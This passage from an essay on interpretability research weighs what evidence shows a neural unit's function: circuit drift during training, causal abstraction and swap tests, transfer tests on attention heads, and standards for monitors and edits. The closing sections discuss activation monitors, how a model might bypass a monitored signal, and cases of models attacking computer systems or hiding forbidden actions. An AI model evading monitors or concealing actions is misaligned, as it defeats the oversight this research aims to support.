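| 8,000 | 42 | 43% | 22% |
| 18,000 | 21 | 25% | 41% |
| 50,000 | 41 | 9% | 55% |
| 143,000 | 31 | 4% | 67% |

The second column gives the smallest number of top-ranked neurons that together have a necessity and sufficiency of at least 50%. A head's score is the lower of its own necessity and sufficiency. Most of the neurons in the later, smaller sets were also in the earlier ones, but they came to act through the head in layer 13 instead of the one in layer 15. An experimenter who had established the layer 15 head's function at step 5,000 would have been wrong about it by the end of training, and could not have detected the change from the model's accuracy.

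The researchers repeated the analysis on ten training runs of a smaller model. In most of them the circuit also shrank to a fraction of its original size. Two runs had sudden setbacks. In one of these, none of the 12 neurons needed at step 50,000 were among the 30 needed at the end, although the setback had not harmed the model's grammar. Evidence about a unit's function therefore applies to one version of one network, and researchers need to check it again after further training.

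### Clean units or typical ones?

The curve and agreement studies both tested a narrow hypothesis about something the experimenters could vary by itself, such as the angle of a curve or the number of a noun. The experimenters could also follow the signal through a few identifiable components. In the GANs, the input was random numbers with no obvious meaning, so Bau and colleagues had to compare the units with the finished picture. Such tests would be much harder to run on a feature labelled "competition in business", because nobody can change how much a text is about business while keeping everything else the same.

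Researchers also chose these units partly because they were easy to study. Cammarata and colleagues picked curve detectors because they are only a step beyond edge detectors, whose existence most researchers accept, because artificial curves are easy to draw, and because few layers separate the neurons from the pixels. Yao and colleagues ranked neurons by estimated effect, added a few by hand to make 21 candidates, and dropped the three that mattered least. They acknowledge that this involved judgment calls. The hand-picking probably mattered little, since all 18 final neurons were among the top 35 in the ranking, and the main scores were measured on sentences not used for the selection. The scores are therefore fair for this circuit, but they don't show how many other behaviours have a circuit this small.

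Bau and colleagues made a rough count of the units with a recognizable correlate in one layer of a GAN that generates living rooms. They showed people the images that most strongly activated each of the layer's 512 units and asked for a one- or two-word description. At least half of the descriptions agreed for 201 units, or 39%. This figure doesn't measure how many units have a known function.

Olah and colleagues are more optimistic. After thousands of hours studying neurons, they believe that most neurons, or in some cases combinations of neurons, are understandable. Cammarata and colleagues expected to understand the curve family in a week but spent months on it. They argue that this much work is usually unnecessary, because a visualization and some dataset examples together reveal a neuron's main function within seconds.

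The cat-and-car neuron in the same network gives reason for doubt. In a 2020 essay, Olah and colleagues concluded from its visualization that it was not responding to anything cats and cars have in common, but Cammarata, the essay's second author, no longer thinks so.

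## What evidence should count as knowing what a unit does?

Researchers have not agreed on how to decide which interpretation of the cat-and-car neuron is right. Several have proposed standards, which differ mainly in what they require beyond showing that the unit matters.

### Hypotheses that could turn out wrong

Leavitt and Morcos start with the claim that feature-selective neurons are the foundation of a network's function, and strengthen it step by step. The original claim can't be tested because "foundation" could mean almost anything. A better version predicts that researchers will find selective neurons, but finding them would prove little, since a network could contain them even if its function didn't depend on them. The next version predicts that removing these neurons will reduce accuracy.

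The final version also predicts where accuracy will fall and by how much. Removing a curve neuron should reduce accuracy on round objects in proportion to the neuron's selectivity for curves. A competing hypothesis is that the network relies on combinations of neurons, in which case removing a direction that represents curves should do more damage than removing single neurons.

This last version is far more useful than a label because an experiment could clearly refute it. But it predicts damage, and redundancy could make that prediction fail even for a neuron that the network uses, such as $u_2$ in the husky network. If the damage does occur, we still don't know what the neuron contributes.

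Leavitt and Morcos also recommend comparing results against a baseline. They draw this lesson from saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly led to a network's decision. Many methods produced nearly the same maps after researchers replaced the network's weights with random ones, and the maps often resembled the output of a simple edge detector. The maps looked convincing because people notice edges too. For unit labels, a comparable baseline would be to apply the same labeling method to random directions or to the units of an untrained network.

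### An algorithm that predicts every swap

Causal abstraction demands a prediction about the unit's role. The researcher writes down an algorithm, says which units carry each of its variables, and checks that swapping those units' values changes the output as the algorithm predicts. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, treat both the network and the algorithm as causal models, meaning sets of variables with a rule for calculating each one from others. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if

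$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

$L$ is the network and $H$ is the algorithm. $i$ is an intervention on the network, such as setting two neurons to chosen values, and $\omega(i)$ is the matching intervention on the algorithm. $\mathrm{Run}$ gives the values of all the variables when the computation finishes, and $\tau$ translates the network's values into the algorithm's. The equation must hold for every intervention on the network that has a matching intervention on the algorithm.

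Their example is a task that psychologists use to test abstract thinking in children and animals. The participant sees two pairs of objects. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does, and "no" if only one does. If we code each object as 0 or 1, one algorithm for the task is

$$B_1 = [x_1 = x_2], \qquad B_2 = [x_3 = x_4], \qquad C = [B_1 = B_2]$$

where a bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. Here is a simplified version of the network that they built by hand for this task:

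$$h_1 = \max(0, x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \max(0, x_2 - x_1), \quad h_3 = \max(0, x_3 - x_4), \quad h_4 = \max(0, x_4 - x_3)$$

$$y = |(h_1 + h_2) - (h_3 + h_4)|$$

The network answers "yes" if $y = 0$. Our hypothesis is that $h_1$ and $h_2$ together carry $B_1$.

On the input (1, 1, 0, 1), only the first pair matches. The four neurons are 0, 0, 0 and 1, so $y$ is 1 and the answer is "no". We then set $h_1$ and $h_2$ to the values they have when the input is (0, 1, 0, 0), where the first pair doesn't match. According to the algorithm, $B_1$ changes from 1 to 0 while $B_2$ stays at 0, so the answer should become "yes". In the network, the neurons become 0, 1, 0 and 1, $y$ falls to 0, and the answer becomes "yes", as the algorithm predicts.

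Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that turn out as predicted. It is 100% for $h_1$ and $h_2$ together and 66% for $h_1$ alone, compared with 50% for a neuron that isn't connected to the output. $h_1$ detects only one of the two kinds of mismatch, because it fires when the first object is 1 and the second is 0, but not when the first is 0 and the second is 1.

Swaps can also distinguish algorithms that always give the same answers. With objects coded as 0 or 1, we could instead compare the first with the third and the second with the fourth, and get the same answer on every input. But the four neurons are all 0 on both (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1), so they can't encode a comparison between the first object and the third.

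In a network trained on this task, researchers found no groups of neurons that matched $B_1$ and $B_2$, but they did find a match after rotating a layer's activation space. A search for a "sameness neuron" in that network would therefore have failed, even though the network computed sameness.

Geiger and colleagues add that a representation must be able to be wrong. If something in the network represents "the second pair matches", it should sometimes indicate a match when the pair doesn't match, and the network's answer should then be wrong in the corresponding way. This suggests checking whether a unit's mistakes predict the network's mistakes, which requires no intervention.

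### Too many explanations

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether such criteria single out one explanation. They trained networks small enough that they could check every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. XOR can be computed in more than one way, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A".

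The researchers tried two algorithms on the XOR network, and both passed the swap test perfectly, each in several places. They also started from parts of the network and found that many could compute XOR on their own, and that the neurons in each of these parts had several valid interpretations.

XOR has only four possible inputs, so few observations could contradict an explanation. A richer task would allow more tests, but a larger network would contain more places where an algorithm might seem to fit. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the problem is better or worse in networks of practical size.

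The replies that Méloux and colleagues discuss include accepting several explanations as long as each lets us predict or control the network, making the criteria stricter, and requiring several kinds of evidence. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) calls a quantity identifiable if it has the same value in every explanation that fits the evidence equally well. This suggests a further reply for single units, which is that we can know what a unit does without knowing the whole algorithm. If ten algorithms pass our tests and the unit signals a mismatch in all ten, the claim about the unit holds whichever one is correct. If the unit means "A or B" in one and "A without B" in another, we need more tests.

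### Too easy a match

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) identifies a more basic problem. The definition of causal abstraction allows translations from a network's activations to an algorithm's variables that are far more complicated than rotations. The paper proves that if there is no limit on how complex these translations can be, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves the task, under fairly mild conditions. The main conditions are that each input produces different activations in every layer, that every layer can still lead to any answer, and that the network is large enough to fit the algorithm's variables.

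If every input produces a distinct internal state, a complicated enough translation can recover the input from that state and calculate each variable of the algorithm from it. After a swap, the translation can select whatever internal state produces the required answer. The translation is then performing the computation that the explanation attributes to the network.

The researchers showed that this can happen in practice, using language models with 31 to 410 million parameters and sentences like those about Mary and John. With a flexible nonlinear translation, the swap test gave perfect scores even for models with random weights. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible translation scored almost perfectly at every stage. A linear translation's scores followed the model's real ability more closely, but they were sometimes higher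 than the model's own score on the task, so using only linear translations may not fully solve the problem.

A match that depends on memorized inputs should fail on new ones. Sutter and colleagues tested a translation on names absent from its training data, and its accuracy was low. Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and keep their definition as a minimum standard, but say that a match is explanatory only if it helps predict what the network will do on untested inputs. They cite work in which linear translations helped predict how models would handle variants of a task, such as comparing prices in a different currency.

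This reply is convincing, but it makes success on new inputs at least as important as the swap test. Sutter and colleagues' results also suggest repeating the search on an untrained copy of the network as a control. A high score on that copy would show that the translation can solve the task by itself.

The problem is smaller for many claims about units. A claim about a single neuron needs no rotation or other remixing of activations. SAE features do depend on a learned translation, but the autoencoder normally learns it without information about the algorithm, so the features can't be tailored to fit it. The problem is greatest for directions trained to pass the swap test, such as those from distributed alignment search.

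### Claims that state their limits

Joshi and colleagues want researchers to specify the quantity they are trying to measure, the interventions that define it, the alternative explanations their evidence can't rule out, and the conditions under which the result should transfer.

Calling a neuron "the refusal neuron" doesn't specify how the neuron was changed, how much the model's behavior changed, or which inputs were tested. A better claim is specific enough that readers can see what would refute it. For example, a researcher might claim that setting the neuron to its average lowers the refusal rate from 90% to 60% on 500 harmful requests in English. The researcher would add that the neuron might signal danger rather than refusal, and that the result should hold for reworded requests but may not hold in other languages.

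In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with the experiments behind them. Readers could take about half of the claims to mean more than the experiments supported. For example, a claim might be that a model "encodes" a concept when the experiment showed only that a classifier could detect the concept in the activations. The count depends on how strongly one reads such verbs, so it doesn't mean that half of the findings were wrong.

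The available interventions determine which explanations we can tell apart. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetized, that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. In the husky network, patching distinguishes $u_1$ from $u_2$ in the same way. Varied data can also help. If every cheerful text in a dataset is about holidays, we can't tell from that dataset whether a unit responds to cheerfulness or to holidays.

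Their strictest requirement is for claims about single cases, such as "this output would have been different without the unit." They consider these counterfactual claims much harder to support than claims about average effects. That seems too strict for a simple ablation, because an experimenter can run a network on the same prompt with and without the unit, unlike a doctor, who can't treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. But a question such as "Would the model have refused if it had recognized the danger?" is hard to answer, because nobody knows which activations would amount to recognizing it.

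Hu and colleagues draw two distinctions that researchers often overlook. A layer can contain information that the network doesn't use, and a unit can affect a behaviour without having a particular role in producing it. They illustrate the second distinction with zebra finches. Suddenly silencing a certain brain area disrupts a bird's song at once, but a bird with permanent damage to the same area soon sings normally again. Sudden silencing also disturbs areas downstream, so its effect doesn't show that the silenced area produces the song.

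To establish a component's role, Hu and colleagues recommend stating the operation it supposedly performs and using that to predict when and where an effect will appear, which later quantities will change, and which will stay roughly the same.

Researchers can then combine interventions to decide between hypotheses. In mice, neurons in both halves of one motor area are active before a planned movement. When researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity soon returned to the correct pattern. When they silenced both, the pattern did not return before the movement was due. This suggests that either half can hold the plan and restore it in the other, which neither experiment could have shown alone.

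### A transfer test for attention heads

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, shows that considerable evidence can accumulate for a role that a component does not have. The study examined attention heads in three language models with seven to eight billion parameters each, using problems about arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and clock times.

Five heads in Qwen2.5-7B seemed to matter especially for problems about clock times. Removing them typically made the right answer about 6.5 times less likely, compared with at most 1.6 times for any other kind of problem. A simple classifier given the activations of heads selected this way could tell fairly accurately which kind of problem the model was solving. Restoring the leading head's normal activation while the model read the prompt repaired 82% of the damage from ablation. The head was therefore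 necessary, its activation contained relevant information, and the damage was reversible.

Quirke found no sign that this head specifically carries the instruction to add or subtract. The test copied the head's activation from a problem about adding times into a matching problem about subtracting them. If the head carried the instruction, the model should have switched towards addition, and the answer to the addition problem did become about 3.4 times as likely. But when the copied activation came from a problem that asked for the *same* operation as the target, the corresponding answer became about 3.8 times as likely. The head seems to have carried something general about the other prompt.

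Without the second comparison, the first result would have looked like a success. A full test needs several comparisons of this kind:

| Source of the new activation | What a similar effect would suggest |
|---|---|
| A problem with the same operation but different details | The head carries general context |
| A problem with a different operation but the same answer | The head carries or favours an answer |
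| Random values that change the activation by the same amount | Any disturbance has this effect |
| The same problem | The copying procedure itself causes the effect |

Quirke gives detailed results for eight heads or groups of heads, from all three models, that had passed the first three tests. Restoring the normal activation at the prompt repaired at least 82% of the damage in each case. None passed the transfer test, where the effect was close to zero, went in the wrong direction, or was no larger than in the comparisons.

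Because the test might have missed a real effect, Quirke checked whether similar interventions could detect instructions known to be present. Adding a direction that represents a task raised Qwen's success rate from 27% to 80% when the prompt didn't specify the task, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task. In a small network trained to add and subtract, an intervention switched the operation in 94% of cases, compared with 33% for the best random change, but this worked in only one of three training runs.

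Neither check involved an attention head in a full-sized model with an explicit instruction to override, so the test may be less sensitive in that situation. The full set of comparisons covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and problem type. The results show that the first three kinds of evidence don't guarantee transfer, but some component may still carry the operation.

Ablation and restoration both keep the head in its original prompt, where the operation, the numbers, the format and the answer all occur together. The transfer test can separate these factors by moving the head's activation to a prompt with a different operation.

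This test can't reveal the function of some units. For example, moving the activation of $u_4$ between pictures has no effect, although we know exactly what that unit contributes. Transfer is the right requirement for a claim that a unit carries a particular piece of information, but a claim that a unit sets a threshold or adjusts the model's confidence needs a different test.

### Standards for monitors, edits and explanations

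These proposals mostly concern explanation, but many people use unit labels for detection or control. In the husky network, $u_1$ detects huskies perfectly, although it has no effect on the output. Someone who wanted to stop the network from ever answering "husky" could set $u_4$ to zero and predict the result exactly, although $u_4$ carries no information about huskies. Only $u_2$ and $u_3$ signal to the rest of the network that a husky is present. Someone who only needs to detect huskies doesn't need proof that a unit has this role.

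Joshi and colleagues similarly suggest that how cleanly a method must separate concepts depends on the task. A classifier can work even if the method mixes concepts, as long as some weighted sum still separates the classes. Steering may require keeping a concept's directions apart from those of other concepts, and changing one item of knowledge may require isolating that item. They leave open how much separation each task needs in practice.

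A monitor needs a correlate that holds in deployment, but even with a good correlate, most alarms can be false when the event is rare. Suppose a unit catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a million requests will produce about 95 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones.

A monitor can meet a lower standard at the start, without causal evidence, but its users have to keep checking it. Joshi and colleagues argue that success on a test set supports wider conclusions only if it rules out explanations that would pass the test and fail elsewhere. They point to classifiers built on SAE features that failed when the data changed. Causal evidence can provide some reassurance, because a model that needs a signal to carry out a harmful request can't easily do so without it. The unit $u_1$ lacks this safeguard, because further training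 could change the layers that feed it without affecting the network's answers. Even with causal evidence, a monitor still needs testing in deployment, because the model may have a second pathway that bypasses the monitored signal.

The effects of editing a unit, including side effects, should be predictable. Measuring them on a few prompts is a start, but the predictions should also hold on new prompts. Looking at what the unit connects to may help, since a preliminary note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that a feature's downstream connections predict whether it will steer the model's behaviour.

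The table sets out tests for these uses. It treats the explanation of a single output separately from the explanation of a unit's general role, because the first requires much less:

| Use | Tests | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Count misses and false alarms on recent data from deployment; include reworded and disguised cases; repeat after each update of the model | Harmless cases that look similar; a simple classifier that reads only the text |
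| Edit | Predict the size and direction of the effect in advance; try new prompts; measure unrelated abilities | Random units; random changes of the same size; asking for the same change in the prompt |
| Explanation of one output | Rerun the same input with only that unit changed, using several replacement values | Other active units; removal of suspected backups |
| Explanation of a unit's role | Predict swaps from a stated algorithm; move the activation to new contexts; measure the effects on particular later units | Competing roles; swaps that preserve the operation or the answer; an untrained network |

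Few units in the literature would pass every test in the last row. The seven arguments for curve detectors meet a high standard of evidence for what makes the neurons fire, but only one of them concerns how the network uses the neurons' output. Most labels that language models write automatically would probably not meet even the first row's standard, since Huang and colleagues found many misses and false alarms among the best of them.

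Leading laboratories have moved towards the less demanding uses. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, but over the past year has turned to research it expects to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced a similar turn at Google DeepMind, from ambitious reverse engineering to solving practical problems directly.

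Part of Anthropic's reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the text may miss more. Monitors that inspect activations could detect what the text leaves out. Anthropic already uses some in production, but the team doesn't consider the underlying tools reliable enough to be a primary safeguard. This is a sensible way to use a correlate whose limits nobody fully knows, provided other safeguards can catch what it misses.

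A correlate isn't enough for Lindsey's other examples. When a model has attacked a real computer system or tried to hide a forbidden action, investigators want to know what it was "thinking" and what led to its decision. They need causal evidence about that particular case, but not a complete account of every unit. Suppose a unit for "this is only a simulation" was active during an attack. To show that this contributed, the investigators would have to rerun the episode with the unit changed and see whether the model still attacked.
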